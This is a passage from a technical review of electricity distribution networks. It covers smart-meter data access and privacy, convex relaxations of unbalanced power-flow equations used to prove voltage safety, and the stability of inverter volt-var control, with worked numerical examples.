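Australia is more permissive towards network companies. They are allowed to receive a home's voltage, current and phase angle as power-quality data, and these together give its power. For example, 240 V and 20 amps in phase make 4.8 kW. An Australian network company can therefore obtain the individual load curve that a British one is not allowed to keep. The AEMC classes the data as confidential and refused requests from energy retailers and the battery company sonnen for access on the same terms. A company that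 operates thousands of home batteries may therefore know less about the local voltages than the network company does.

A separate rule of December 2025 partly closes that gap. From 30 November 2028, customers and their AEMO-accredited representatives, with the customers' consent, will be able to request real-time data, according to AEMO's *Real-Time Data (RTD)*. AEMC's *Enhancing Distribution Network Planning and Reporting* (2026) requires network companies to report more data publicly, under guidelines due by March 2028 that they must comply with by September 2028. AEMC expects the guidelines to cover low-voltage networks but declined to set a minimum in the rule.

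### What privacy protection costs the network model

Combined meter readings from several homes don't show where the load is. If three homes draw 12 kW in total, each may be drawing 4 kW, or one may be drawing all of it. If each home has its own 0.3-ohm connection, the voltage drop across a loaded connection is about 5 V in the first case and 16 V in the second. Combining readings also protects privacy imperfectly, because when two of the three homes are empty, the total is nearly the third home's load.

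Urquhart and colleagues also couldn't move a customer's readings from one feeder's total to another's when they found that the customer belonged to a different feeder, because the individual readings no longer existed. Someone had to correct the company's database and collect the data again, which took too long for an algorithm that repeatedly checks and corrects its own results. They thought individual half-hourly readings would improve both feeder identification and load estimates, but they had none, so they couldn't measure the improvement.

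Collecting only voltages costs less. The trial's voltage-based method assigned 83% of meters to the correct phase without using consumption data, and voltage readings can be checked directly against the safety limit. But they don't show who caused a voltage drop or how much current is in the cable, so a model built on them alone can miss an overload.

A meter can also do the calculation itself and send only the result, such as an alarm when the voltage crosses a limit. The trial tested whether such alarms could reveal unregistered solar systems and car chargers. The team found only rudimentary patterns because alarms tended to have several causes at once, so it went back to using full voltage records. An alarm is enough to report a violation, but it can't be reanalysed later for another purpose.

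Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that they barely depend on any one household. Formally, if D and D′ are data sets that differ in one household, a method M satisfies it when, for every set of possible outputs S,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],**

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. (This ε has nothing to do with the model-error probability used earlier.) For a total to which one home can add at most 10 kW, the standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10/ε kW. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 kW. That is trivial for a town of 10,000 homes drawing 10,000 kW, but serious for a street of 66 homes drawing 66 kW.

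Protecting a household's whole day of 48 half-hourly readings at the same ε requires more noise than protecting a single reading. The simplest method divides ε among the readings, which increases the noise on each to about 680 kW. Refined methods with a slightly weaker guarantee add much less noise, but it would still exceed the street's load. Averaging over many days removes some of the noise, which helps planners but not a controller that has to act immediately.

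### Transformer monitors and inverters

A monitor at the local transformer avoids most of the privacy problem because it measures the whole street. It records the voltage and current on each phase, often every minute, and can send the readings directly to the network company. In the ten-home example, it would show 217 amps on one phase instead of 72 on each of three, so the company would know how the export divides between phases even if it didn't know which phase each home is on.

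The monitor doesn't measure how the load is spread along the cable, so a low reading doesn't prove that the street is safe. Suppose those ten homes export 217 amps from the far end while homes close to the transformer, on the same phase, consume 217 amps. The monitor reads almost no current, but the voltage at the far end is still about 11 V higher than at the transformer.

Few British transformers have a monitor. Urquhart and colleagues expected cost to keep monitored sites a small minority through the investment period that ends in 2028, and the system's own reports suggested that many installed units weren't working properly. They estimated that SMITN's methods would save £740,000 a year, mostly because fewer monitors would be installed. Smart meters are spreading faster. British suppliers had a target of 74.5% of relevant homes by the end of 2025, according to the consultation on the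 UK government's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025*, and Australia aims for all homes by 2030. The free Australian data leave out meters installed before December 2018 and those without working remote communications.

Solar and battery inverters are another source of voltage readings, because they have to measure the voltage continuously to stay in step with the network. Many upload readings to the manufacturer every few minutes. In Australia, where rooftop solar is common, these could cover a large part of many streets. But the manufacturers hold the data, so a network company generally needs an agreement with each of them, and the data leaves out homes without solar or batteries. An inverter also measures the voltage at its own terminals rather than at the meter, where the limit applies. If the wiring between the two has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, exporting 5 kW makes the inverter's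 reading about 2 V higher than the voltage at the meter.

### Are there enough measurements?

A network is observable if the available measurements determine all of its voltages and flows. If the wiring and impedances are known exactly, a street of 66 homes, each on one phase, has 137 unknowns. Each home's voltage has a size and an angle, which makes 132. The three voltages at the transformer add six, and one angle can be set to zero because only differences between angles matter. The circuit equations give every current once these 137 values are known.

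About 20% of SMITN's customers supplied one-minute voltages. The same share here would be 13 homes, giving 13 measurements. A transformer monitor adds nine (voltage, active power and reactive power on each phase), which makes 22 measurements for 137 unknowns. If all 66 homes had meters under the new Australian rule, they would supply 198 measurements, three each, and the surplus of 61 would help to expose faulty meters. With 40 such homes and a transformer monitor, the total would be 129, which is still too few.

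Finding all the unknowns requires at least as many measurements as unknowns, but that may not be enough, because some measurements may repeat information that others already give. The matrix H records how much each measurement changes when each unknown changes slightly. The network is observable near a given operating point if the rank of H, the number of independent rows, equals the number of unknowns. Two unmetered homes on the same phase that join the cable at the same point have identical effects on every other home's voltage, so any number of readings elsewhere can at best give their combined load.

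Network companies fill such gaps with substitute loads, usually called pseudo-measurements. For homes without smart meters, Urquhart and colleagues compared scaling up the readings of neighbours who had them with scaling standard daily profiles to each home's estimated annual use. The standard profiles came from Elexon, which runs Britain's electricity settlement, and were more accurate. With a substitute for each missing load, the matrix reaches full rank and the software produces a voltage for every home, but some of those voltages still depend on assumptions about typical household use.

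The risk is that many real loads differ from their substitutes in the same direction at once. Suppose each of the 66 estimates has a standard error of 1.5 kW. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the street's total is about 12 kW. If a cold evening or a cheap tariff causes a correlation of only 0.2 between the errors of each pair of homes, it is about 46 kW. A transformer monitor would correct the total but not its distribution along the cable. A state estimator that assumes independence would give far too narrow a margin, and a proof based on that margin would contain the same error.

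If the proof instead allowed each unread home any load its connection can carry, hardly any controller would pass. At 80 amps each, 66 homes could draw about 1,200 kW, which is more than a typical street transformer can supply. The set H of household behaviour in the specification therefore has to be much narrower than the wiring allows.

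## Can the power-flow equations of an unbalanced feeder give proofs of safety?

If a network company has correct wiring records and a reading from every home, a computer can solve the circuit equations for that set of loads and find every voltage in a fraction of a second. But a safety proof has to cover every combination of load and export that the specification allows, and there are infinitely many. The equations are also nonlinear. Dai (2026), in *DistFlow and Its Conic Relaxation*, notes that even on a network without loops it is NP-hard to decide whether any operating point satisfies all the limits, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore work with simplified equations. Whether a result still counts as a proof depends on the direction of the error the simplification introduces.

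### One line, one phase

Consider a feeder whose two nodes are a transformer and a group of homes, joined by a line with resistance R and reactance X. Let P and Q be the active and reactive power that arrive at the homes, with P negative when they export. Let v₀ and v₁ be the squared voltages at the transformer and the homes, and ℓ the squared current.

Power is voltage times current, so ℓ = (P² + Q²)/v₁. The transformer voltage is V₁, the voltage at the homes, plus the drop derived earlier, whose small out-of-step term now stays in. Adding the squares of the in-step part, V₁ + (RP + XQ)/V₁, and the out-of-step part, (XP − RQ)/V₁, gives the voltage equation, and the line's losses give the power that leaves the transformer:

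- **v₁ = v₀ − 2(RP + XQ) − (R² + X²)ℓ**
- **ℓ = (P² + Q²)/v₁**
- **P₀ = P + Rℓ and Q₀ = Q + Xℓ**

On a longer feeder, each line has its own copy of these equations, and the power arriving at a node supplies the load there plus the power entering the outgoing lines, including their losses. Farivar and Low (2012), in *Branch Flow Model*, trace these branch-flow equations to Baran and Wu, who used them to decide where to put capacitors. The equations leave out voltage angles. Farivar and Low prove that the angles can always be calculated afterwards on a radial network, but may be inconsistent around a loop if the network has one.

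The linear version leaves out the losses, that is, every term with ℓ:

**v₁ ≈ v₀ − 2(RP + XQ)**

On the street with ten homes on one phase (0.05 ohms out and back, 245 V at the transformer, no reactance), the linear equation comes within 0.3 V of the full equations whether the homes export or draw 50 kW. When they export, it gives 255.0 V and the full equations give 254.8 V. When they draw, it gives 234.6 V and the full equations give 234.3 V.

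The linear equation overestimates v₁ in both cases because it omits the term (R² + X²)ℓ, which can only lower v₁. Gan, Li and colleagues (2013) prove in *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks* that this holds on every radial single-phase network. The linear equation is therefore conservative when checking for high voltage from solar export at noon, but it can miss low voltage in the evening.

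### A relaxation that allows fictitious current

Controllers usually have to choose among many permitted settings, and the problem of finding the cheapest one that respects the circuit equations and the limits goes by the name of optimal power flow. Only one of the branch-flow equations is nonlinear, the one for the current. The standard trick is to replace it with an inequality:

**ℓ ≥ (P² + Q²)/v₁**

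The original equation confines the solution to the curved surface of a cone, and the inequality also allows points inside the cone. This larger set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays in the set, and standard software reliably finds the best point in such a set. Replacing the equation with the inequality is called the second-order cone relaxation. If an optimal point of the relaxation lies on the surface, it satisfies the original equations and so solves the original problem. The relaxation is exact if all of its optimal points lie on the surface.

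This should hold in ordinary cases because a point inside the cone has more current than the power flow requires. The extra current adds losses, which cost money, so an optimiser that minimises cost moves to the surface of the cone.

Rooftop solar can remove that reason. In the ten-home street, let the homes export a fixed 50 kW and set the usual upper limit of 253 V. The real voltage is 254.8 V, so no solution exists. The relaxed problem does have one. Raising ℓ lowers v₁ in the voltage equation, and nothing caps ℓ. With volts squared throughout, the limit requires

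60,025 + 5,000 − 0.0025ℓ ≤ 64,009,

which gives ℓ ≥ 406,400, a current of about 637 amps. Exporting 50 kW at 253 V takes only 198 amps. The other 440 amps or so have no physical cause. They waste 18 kW in the cable on top of the real losses of 2 kW, and they bring the calculated voltage down to exactly 253 V. An optimiser told to minimise losses can't remove them, because the relaxed problem has no solution with less current.

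If the inverters may reduce their output, the result depends on the objective. Maximising the power delivered to the transformer penalises fictitious losses, so the relaxed answer is correct, with 40.5 kW of export at 160 amps. If the objective is instead to maximise the homes' export, these losses don't affect it, and the optimiser keeps all 50 kW. A cable rating of 300 amps reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

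| Calculation, with the aim of maximum export | Export accepted | Real voltage at that export |
|---|---|---|
| Full equations | 40.5 kW | 253.0 V |
| Linear equation | 39.8 kW | 252.9 V |
| Cone relaxation, current limited to 300 A | 42.1 kW | 253.3 V |
| Cone relaxation, no current limit | All 50 kW | 254.8 V |

### Conditions for exactness

Two well-known theorems say when the cone relaxation is exact on a radial single-phase network, and they give up different things.

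Farivar and Low allow any voltage limits but require that loads have no upper bound and that the cost is convex, rises with current and does not rise with load. To prove their result, suppose an optimal point had more current on some line than its power flow required. Lowering ℓ on that line by a small amount ε and adding half of the saved losses to the load at each end would leave every voltage unchanged, satisfy all the equations and lower the cost, so the point wasn't optimal. The step fails if a node can't absorb the extra load. Turning down a solar inverter serves the same purpose as adding load, which is why the 40.5 kW answer was correct, but a home with a fixed load and no controllable device can't make either adjustment.

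Gan and colleagues allow fixed loads and instead restrict voltage and reverse flow. They assume that the cost strictly increases with the power taken from the substation, and they set two conditions. The one on voltage, C2, is that at every relaxed optimum the linear equation already gives voltages below the upper limit. Since the true voltages are lower still, the upper limit then plays no part. The one on reverse flow, C1, uses a matrix for each line,

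**A = I − (2/v_min) · (R, X)ᵀ (P̂, Q̂),**

where I is the two-by-two identity matrix, v_min is the squared lower voltage limit, and P̂ and Q̂ are the largest reverse flows possible on the line if losses are ignored, or zero if power can only flow outwards. Take any line and any stretch of feeder between it and the substation. C1 requires that the product of the matrices along the stretch, applied to that line's own (R, X), has only positive entries. In physical terms, if the losses on one line fall, the reverse flow on every line above it must rise. C1 always holds when nobody exports, and it also holds when all the lines use the same type of cable and the exports are not extreme.

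Only C1 can be checked in advance, because C2 refers to the solution. Gan and colleagues therefore add C2 to the problem as a constraint, which excludes some permitted operating points near the upper limit. A feeder with a single line always satisfies C1, so the failure with 50 kW was due only to C2. With the extra constraint, the relaxation accepts at most 39.8 kW in that street, about 0.6 kW less than the cable could take.

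The constraint also removed little of the allowed voltage range on six test networks. The largest reduction was on a 13-node feeder, where it lowered a limit of 1.10 per unit to about 1.083, or from 253 V to 249 V on a 230 V supply. That figure comes from 1,000 random samples, so the true maximum reduction may be larger. C1 held on all six networks, with the smallest margin on a Californian network whose single 5 MW solar plant exceeds peak load by 30%. There, C1 would still hold until the plant and the capacitors grew by another 30%. But four of the six networks are unbalanced three-phase feeders, and Gan and colleagues split their loads evenly and treated the phases as separate circuits before testing them.

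*AC OPF in Radial Distribution Networks* (Christakou, Tomozei and colleagues, 2015) disputes Farivar and Low's claim on other grounds. According to *Properties of Convex Optimal Power Flow Model Based on Power Loss Relaxation* (2019), it objects that their model only approximates the limit on a line's current. The model also omits the capacitance of real lines, which draws a current of its own. The theorem still holds for the model. Omitting capacitance should matter more on long medium-voltage cables than on a few hundred metres of street cable. *An Exact Convex Formulation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Distribution Networks* (2016) adds the missing elements.

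Real feeders include homes that a controller can adjust and homes that it can't, and a single area with a lot of solar may violate C1 for the whole network. Dai therefore splits a feeder into adjustable and fixed parts, checks each part with the argument that suits it, and shows when the local results together imply exactness for the whole feeder. A line with large reverse flow needs no check of the second kind if controllable devices sit at both of its ends, which is useful in practice. The certificate requires a candidate solution to the original problem, and the model is again single-phase and balanced.

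### Why load on one phase can raise the voltage on another

With three phases, the voltages and currents become lists of three complex numbers, and the line needs a three-by-three matrix:

**V₀ − V₁ = Z I, where Z has rows (Z_aa, Z_ab, Z_ac), (Z_ba, Z_bb, Z_bc) and (Z_ca, Z_cb, Z_cc).**

The diagonal entries are the impedances that each phase's own current meets. The others describe how current in one phase changes the voltage of another, through the magnetic field between the wires and through the neutral that they share. If losses are small and the three voltages stay nearly equal and a third of a cycle apart, a linear equation follows. In the form that de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems*, the fall in squared voltage on phase a due to active power is

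**2R_aa·P_a + (√3·X_ab − R_ab)·P_b − (√3·X_ac + R_ac)·P_c.**

The last coefficient is negative, so power drawn on phase c raises the voltage on phase a.

The shared neutral gives the easiest explanation of why load on one phase can raise the voltage on another. A home on phase a receives the voltage between its phase wire and the neutral. When neighbours on phase c draw current, it returns along the neutral and causes a voltage drop there, in step with phase c. When phase a peaks, phase c is at minus half its own peak, so the neutral at the homes is slightly negative and the voltage the home receives rises by half of the neutral's peak drop. Magnetic coupling adds an effect that depends on the order of the phases, so load on one neighbouring phase raises the voltage and load on the other lowers it.

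In the ten-home street, half of the 0.05 ohms is in the neutral. If the ten homes draw 50 kW on phase c and nothing on phase a, the voltage on phase c falls to 234.3 V, as before, and the voltage on phase a rises from 245 V to 247.7 V. The load on phase c therefore removes a third of the 8 V of headroom for a solar home on phase a.

The linear equation puts phase a at 247.5 V, only 0.2 V below the true value. Gan and colleagues' argument that the linear equation errs on the safe side doesn't carry over to unbalanced feeders, because it relies on the linear voltage always being an upper bound, as it was on a single phase.

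The loss of monotonicity, the rule that more consumption always means lower voltage, is more serious. On a single phase, a controller can check the two extremes, everyone exporting fully and everyone drawing fully, and infer that every combination in between is safe. De Carvalho and colleagues show that phase coupling breaks this inference, which matters a good deal when limits are set household by household.

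### Semidefinite relaxations

The cone relaxation discards the voltage angles. That does no harm on a single-phase tree, but the coupling between phases depends on the angles between them, so a three-phase relaxation has to keep them. The usual method puts all the complex voltages in one list V and forms the matrix

**W = V Vᴴ,**

in which each entry is one voltage times the complex conjugate of another. The diagonal holds the squared voltages and the other entries hold the relative angles. Squared voltages and power injections are both linear in W, so the circuit equations become simple. The difficulty moves into two requirements on W itself. It must be positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues, and it must have rank one, which means that only one eigenvalue differs from zero. The first requirement is convex. Dropping the second gives the semidefinite relaxation.

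A matrix of higher rank acts like an average of several voltage patterns. Suppose a home has 240 V in one pattern and 260 V in another. The average of the squares corresponds to about 250 V, which is within a 253 V limit even though the second pattern exceeds it. A real feeder has only one voltage pattern at a time, so a solution of higher rank does not describe a state it could be in.

*Network-Level Optimization for Unbalanced Power Distribution System* (2021) reports that no guarantee of exactness existed for unbalanced three-phase feeders. Published studies had run into numerical instability, and for some network parameters and objectives the semidefinite solutions were physically impossible. Larger problems also take longer to solve. On a single-phase version of a 123-node feeder, Gan and colleagues needed 33 seconds for the semidefinite relaxation and 3 seconds for the cone relaxation,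 and a matrix for three phases has nine times as many entries.

*DOE-Constrained Distributed Battery Coordination in Unbalanced Distribution Networks* (Fang, Toler and colleagues, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for the solution to have rank one. The conditions are that the network is radial, every line has all three phases, and the objective includes a penalty on losses that is large enough relative to the other terms. The penalty discourages fictitious losses, much as it does in the single-phase case, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold for its size. On a modified 13-node test feeder with two batteries, the second-largest eigenvalue was never more than about five billionths of the largest, so the solutions were effectively rank one. The standard version of that feeder has some branches with only one or two phases. If the modified version keeps them, the theorem doesn't apply and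 the evidence for exactness there is only numerical.

The theorem also leaves out two common features of real networks. First, it covers only loads between a phase and the neutral, but some loads connect between two phases (a delta connection). The power that a delta load takes from each phase wire depends on the voltages. A model of several delta loads at one node needs extra variables for the currents inside the delta, and a proof of exactness would have to cover those too. Second, the theorem leaves out the neutral wire. A three-by-three matrix can account for it as long as all the return current stays in that wire, as in the ten-home example. Where the neutral also connects to earth at the homes, part of the current returns through the ground, and the model needs a fourth row and column at every node.

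### From a relaxation to a proof

If a relaxed problem has no solution, the original has none either, because relaxing a problem only adds candidates. Suppose the export is again fixed at 50 kW, but the current is now limited to 300 amps. The squared voltage at the homes is at least 65,025 − 0.0025 × 90,000 = 64,800, so the voltage is at least about 254.6 V. Even fictitious current can't bring it down to 253 V, which proves that 50 kW is too much for this street. Anyone can check this arithmetic without trusting the software that found it, which is what a verifier needs. *Certifying the Nonexistence of Feasible Path Between Power System Operating Points* (2025) applies the same logic to a harder question, using a relaxation to certify that a power system cannot move from one operating point to another without breaking a limit.

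A solution to the relaxed problem does not prove that the network is safe. The same 50 kW had a relaxed solution at 637 amps, but in reality it breaks the limit. This gap also appears in good recent work by Fang and colleagues, who want a whole range of battery outputs to be safe. They prove that the extreme combinations of outputs correspond to real network states. For the combinations in between, they average the matrices of the extremes, but an average of rank-one matrices usually has a higher rank. They therefore claim only that these combinations satisfy the relaxation.

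Relaxations can still prove safety if they are used to search for a violation instead of a safe state. If even the relaxed problem has no violation, the full equations have none either. For any export between 0 and 39 kW from the ten-home street, the squared voltage is at most 60,025 + 3,900 = 63,925, or 252.8 V, so no export in that range can take the street above 253 V. However, the cone relaxation always allows more current, so by itself it can never rule out an overloaded cable or a low voltage. For a load of 50 kW, even the full equations have a second solution, at 10.7 V and about 4,700 amps. A fuse would blow long before a street reached that state, but a proof has to exclude it explicitly, for instance with a separate limit on current.

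Unlike a relaxation, which enlarges the set of allowed points, an inner approximation shrinks it to a simpler set that lies wholly inside the safe one. Every point in the smaller set is safe, but some capacity goes unused. For example, on a winter evening the transformer might be at 225 V, with a lower limit of 216 V. The linear equation allows the ten homes to draw 39.7 kW together, but the real voltage at that load is 215.8 V, below the limit. The inner approximation allows for the linear equation's largest error at currents up to 200 amps by subtracting 0.0025 × 40,000 = 100 from the squared voltage. The permitted load falls to 38.7 kW, at which the current is 179 amps, within the assumed range. The true maximum is 38.9 kW, so about half a percent of the capacity goes unused.

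*Convex inner approximation of the feeder hosting capacity limits on dispatchable demand* (2019) does this for whole feeders and compares the result with the linear model in three scenarios, solving the full power flow as a check. The inner approximation's operating ranges respected the limits where the linear model's could break them. In one scenario the inverters were already supplying all the reactive power they could, so they could not correct the linear model's error.

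These guarantees hold for balanced radial feeders. *Decomposed Phase Analysis using Convex Inner Approximations* (2023) states this limit and aims to adapt the method to feeders with coupled and unequally loaded phases. The obvious approach for those feeders is to use the linear three-phase equation and add a margin for its error, which requires an upper bound on that error. Sankur, Dobbe and colleagues (2016), in *A Linearized Power Flow Model for Optimization in Unbalanced Distribution Systems*, found that their linear model led to nearly the same control decisions as a semidefinite relaxation on standard test feeders. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about those feeders under the simulated loads. There seem to be no published error bounds that hold across a whole set H of household behaviour on an unbalanced feeder. De Carvalho and colleagues have a guarantee within the linear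 model, but for the full equations they check seven combinations of loaded and unloaded phases and warn that other cases might still break a limit.

Crude but rigorous bounds are easy to find. In the ten-home street, the voltage drop along the neutral was 5.3 V, so it couldn't raise phase a by more than 5.3 V, whatever the timing of the current on phase c. The actual rise was 2.7 V. A controller that had to allow for 5.3 V would lose another 2.6 V of headroom. At roughly 5 kW of export per volt, that is about 13 kW, a third of what the street could otherwise export.

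## Do inverters that respond to their own voltage remain stable together?

Solving power-flow equations takes a computer with a model of the feeder. An inverter can help control the voltage without one, because it already measures the voltage at its own terminals and can change its output within seconds. Standards therefore require new inverters to follow fixed response rules, which need no communication. Each rule is easy to check on its own, but every inverter's response changes the voltage that its neighbours measure. Together the inverters form a feedback loop, which oscillates if they respond too strongly.

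### The curves in the standards

A volt-var curve sets an inverter's reactive power according to the voltage it measures. Within a deadband around the nominal voltage, the inverter neither absorbs nor supplies reactive power. Above the deadband, it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the excess voltage, up to a maximum, and this lowers the voltage. Below the deadband, it supplies reactive power. *From droop to optimality* (2023) describes such a rule as a nonlinear proportional controller whose gain is the slope of the curve.

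The table gives the default points as percentages of the inverter's rating. IEEE 1547-2018 is the American standard, and its Category B is meant for networks with a lot of solar. AS/NZS 4777.2 is the Australian and New Zealand standard. Its region A covers large interconnected grids, region B smaller ones and region C isolated systems. SA Power Networks' *Solar inverter settings* lists the points for region A, and an inverter manual, *Reactive Power/ Voltage Characteristic Q(U)(CEI 0-21)*, lists them for all the regions. The slope in the last column is the change in reactive power, as a fraction of the rating, divided by the per-unit change in voltage. For Category B it is 0.44/0.06, or about 7.3.

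| Default volt-var curve | Supplies its maximum | Deadband | Absorbs its maximum | Slope when absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547-2018, Category B | 44% at 0.92 per unit | 0.98–1.02 per unit | 44% at 1.08 per unit | 7.3 |
| Australia A | 44% at 207 V | 220–240 V | 60% at 258 V | 7.7 |
| Australia B | 30% at 205 V | 220–235 V | 40% at 255 V | 4.6 |
| Australia C | 44% at 215 V | 230–240 V | 60% at 255 V | 9.2 |
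| New Zealand | 60% at 207 V | 220–235 V | 60% at 244 V | 15.3 |

A volt-watt curve caps active power when the voltage is high. In Australia A, the cap is 100% of the rating up to 253 V and falls in a straight line to 20% at 260 V, a slope of about 26. In Western Australia, the reduction starts at 250 V, according to Western Power's *Transition requirements for new standards AS/NZS 4777.2:2020*. The IEEE default curve starts the reduction at 1.06 per unit and reaches 20% or less at 1.10 per unit.

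The Australian standard requires inverters to run both rules at the same time (Endeavour Energy, *Inverter Advice*, 2021), whereas IEEE 1547-2018 requires only that inverters be able to follow such rules. Ropp (2019), in *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives*, notes that an inverter left at its default settings exchanges no reactive power, and that the network company decides whether to activate the rules.

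Reactive power also uses part of the inverter's capacity. Ropp distinguishes watt-priority mode, in which an inverter at its limit cuts reactive power, from var-priority mode, in which it cuts active power. In var-priority mode, an inverter that absorbs reactive power equal to 60% of its rating has √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of its rating left for active power. A volt-var curve can therefore reduce the energy a household generates, even though the curve sets only reactive power.

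### How one inverter affects the others

Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018), in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, use the linear power-flow model and treat household loads and solar output as constant while the inverters respond. The voltages are then

**v = Xq + v₀,**

where q lists the reactive power that each inverter supplies (negative when it absorbs) and v₀ lists the voltages that would occur if q were zero. The entry X_ij is the reactance of all the wires that homes i and j share on their paths to the substation. Neighbours at the far end of a street share most of their path, so each strongly affects the other's voltage. No entry of X is negative, which means that reactive power absorbed at one home never raises the voltage at another.

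Each inverter then applies its own curve f to its own voltage:

**q(t+1) = f(v(t)).**

This is the immediate update, in which the inverter jumps straight to the value on the curve.

An example with assumed values shows how the number of inverters affects the loop gain. Suppose a group of inverters follows the Category B curve, and all of them update in step. They share a reactance of 0.005 per unit on the rating of one inverter, with no other reactance between them. For a 5 kVA inverter on a 230 V supply, that is about 0.05 ohms. The loop gain is the slope of the curve times the reactance times the number of inverters, which gives 0.04 for one inverter, 0.73 for 20 and 1.47 for 40.

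Suppose the voltage is 1.05 per unit when no inverter absorbs anything. Twenty inverters each absorb 22% of their rating, which lowers the voltage to 1.028. Because they now measure a smaller excess, they reduce their absorption to 6%, and the voltage rises to 1.044. The swings keep shrinking until the voltage settles at about 1.037. Forty inverters also start by absorbing 22% each, but this lowers the voltage to 1.006, inside the deadband, so all 40 stop absorbing and the voltage returns to 1.05. The cycle repeats for as long as the conditions last, and the inverters never reach the steady state at about 1.032. On a 230 V supply, the voltage swings by 10 V at every update.

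With the same shared reactance, the loop gain passes 1 at 28 inverters for the Category B curve and at 14 for New Zealand's steeper curve. These are large numbers for a single street. Forty 5 kVA inverters on one phase could export about 870 amps, far more than a street cable can carry. Instability is more plausible on a long medium-voltage line, which has more reactance and thousands of inverters behind it. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) also suggests that instability is more likely on large networks.

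### Why a loop gain below one is enough

Zhou and colleagues prove that the system has exactly one steady state. Let |Δq| list how far each inverter's reactive power is from its steady value, ignoring signs, and let A be the diagonal matrix of the steepest slopes of the curves. The voltage at home i is then off by at most the sum of X_ij|Δq_j| over all the homes j, and the inverter's next response is off by at most its slope times that sum. Writing this for all the inverters at once gives

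**|Δq(t+1)| ≤ AX |Δq(t)|.**

After t updates, the errors are at most (AX)ᵗ times the original ones. This factor shrinks to zero if the spectral radius of AX, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below one. The spectral radius generalizes the loop gain in the example. The argument still holds with deadbands, because a flat part of the curve has a slope of zero, and with limits on reactive power, because clipping two values to the same range never moves them further apart.

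Zhou and colleagues prove convergence under a slightly stricter condition, that the largest singular value of AX is below one. They also offer a cruder check that multiplies the steepest slope by the largest row sum of X and needs no eigenvalues. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (Russell, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) uses the spectral radius itself to choose each inverter's slope. Earlier design methods avoided the spectral radius condition because the set of slopes that satisfies it may not be convex. In simulations on a realistic feeder in Vermont, this looser condition allowed better voltage regulation than the stricter ones, although the software isn't guaranteed to find the best slopes overall.

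The condition is unusually tolerant of poor network records. Because X has no negative entries, increasing any of them cannot reduce the spectral radius. A company that doesn't know its cable impedances can use the highest plausible value for each, and if the loop gain is still below one, the real loop gain is too. It is harder to protect a proof about voltage limits against poor records this way, because an impedance that is a cautious assumption in one calculation may not be cautious in another.

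Under the same condition, the inverters also converge if they update at different moments and with modest delays. An inverter that acts on an old reading responds to old errors, but those errors were already within a bound that shrinks over time.

### Filtered updates

Most designs for steeper curves let the inverter move only part of the way towards the curve at each step:

**q(t+1) = (1 − γ)q(t) + γf(v(t)).**

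In a group with loop gain g, each update multiplies the error by 1 − γ(1 + g). If γ is below 2/(1 + g), this factor is between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks. Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole networks, with g replaced by the largest eigenvalue of AX. The 40 inverters above need γ below 0.81. If they move halfway at each step (γ = 0.5), the voltage goes from 1.05 to 1.028, then 1.033, and settles at 1.032.

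Real inverters usually have some filtering. The IEEE default gives an inverter five seconds to complete 90% of its response. A device that approaches its target smoothly and updates ten times a second has a γ of about 0.045, which would keep the loop stable up to a gain of about 43. A device that recalculates every few seconds and jumps straight to its new target has no such protection. Russell and colleagues analyse the unfiltered case with one-second steps as the worst case, because the standard doesn't strictly require gradual updates.

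With filtering, however, stability depends on timing. If every voltage reading is one step old, the 40 inverters need γ below 1/1.47, or 0.68, instead of 0.81, and longer delays lower the limit further. A proof for a feeder whose loop gain exceeds one must therefore include each inverter model's update interval and measurement delay, both of which may differ between manufacturers.

### Stability against accuracy

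A proportional rule never removes the whole voltage error, because the inverter stops absorbing once the error is gone. In the shared-reactance example, the part of the voltage above the deadband falls to 1/(1 + g) of its original size. Immediate updates require g to be below one, so they remove less than half of this excess. With filtering, a loop gain g of 9 would remove nine-tenths of it if γ is below 0.2.

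Zhou and colleagues call this conflict a fundamental limitation of immediate updates. They show that the steady state minimises the sum of two penalties, one on providing reactive power and one on voltage deviations. A steeper curve corresponds to a smaller penalty on reactive power, so it brings the voltages closer to nominal, but it also raises the loop gain. Filtering changes how the inverters reach the steady state but not the steady state itself.

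No choice of slope overcomes the limit on reactive power. Low reactance in a street cable keeps the loop gain low and the inverters stable, but it also means that their reactive power hardly corrects the voltage. *Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017) found in simulation that the IEEE volt-var settings of the time let the voltage exceed the upper limit of 1.05 per unit, while volt-var and volt-watt slopes designed together for the simulated feeder gave better results.

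### Learned curves

The proofs require only that the response never increases as the voltage rises and that its slope is limited. The curve doesn't have to be made of straight lines, so researchers have replaced the standard one with small neural networks whose design guarantees both properties.

In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) train such networks to imitate the solutions of an optimal power flow, which weighs voltage deviations against losses. Their theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point if the step size is below 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²) and no greater than one, where L limits the slope of the learned functions and ‖X‖ is the largest eigenvalue of X. The proof shows that the distance from the steady state, measured as (v − v\*)ᵀX⁻¹(v − v\*), falls at every step. For the 40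 inverters, the step size must be below 0.63, which is somewhat stricter than Zhou and colleagues' limit of 0.81.

The new element is communication. Earlier learned rules required each inverter's response to fall as its own voltage rose. Yuan and colleagues let inverters exchange voltage readings and require only that, for any two voltage patterns v and v′,

**Σ [fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(v′)] · [vᵢ − v′ᵢ] ≤ 0.**

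The control rule is the negative gradient of a trained neural network whose output is always a convex function of the voltages. One inverter may then respond in the "wrong" direction if the others compensate. In reported tests on a model of a university campus with 49 nodes and 13 solar generators, using the full power-flow equations, communication improved performance.

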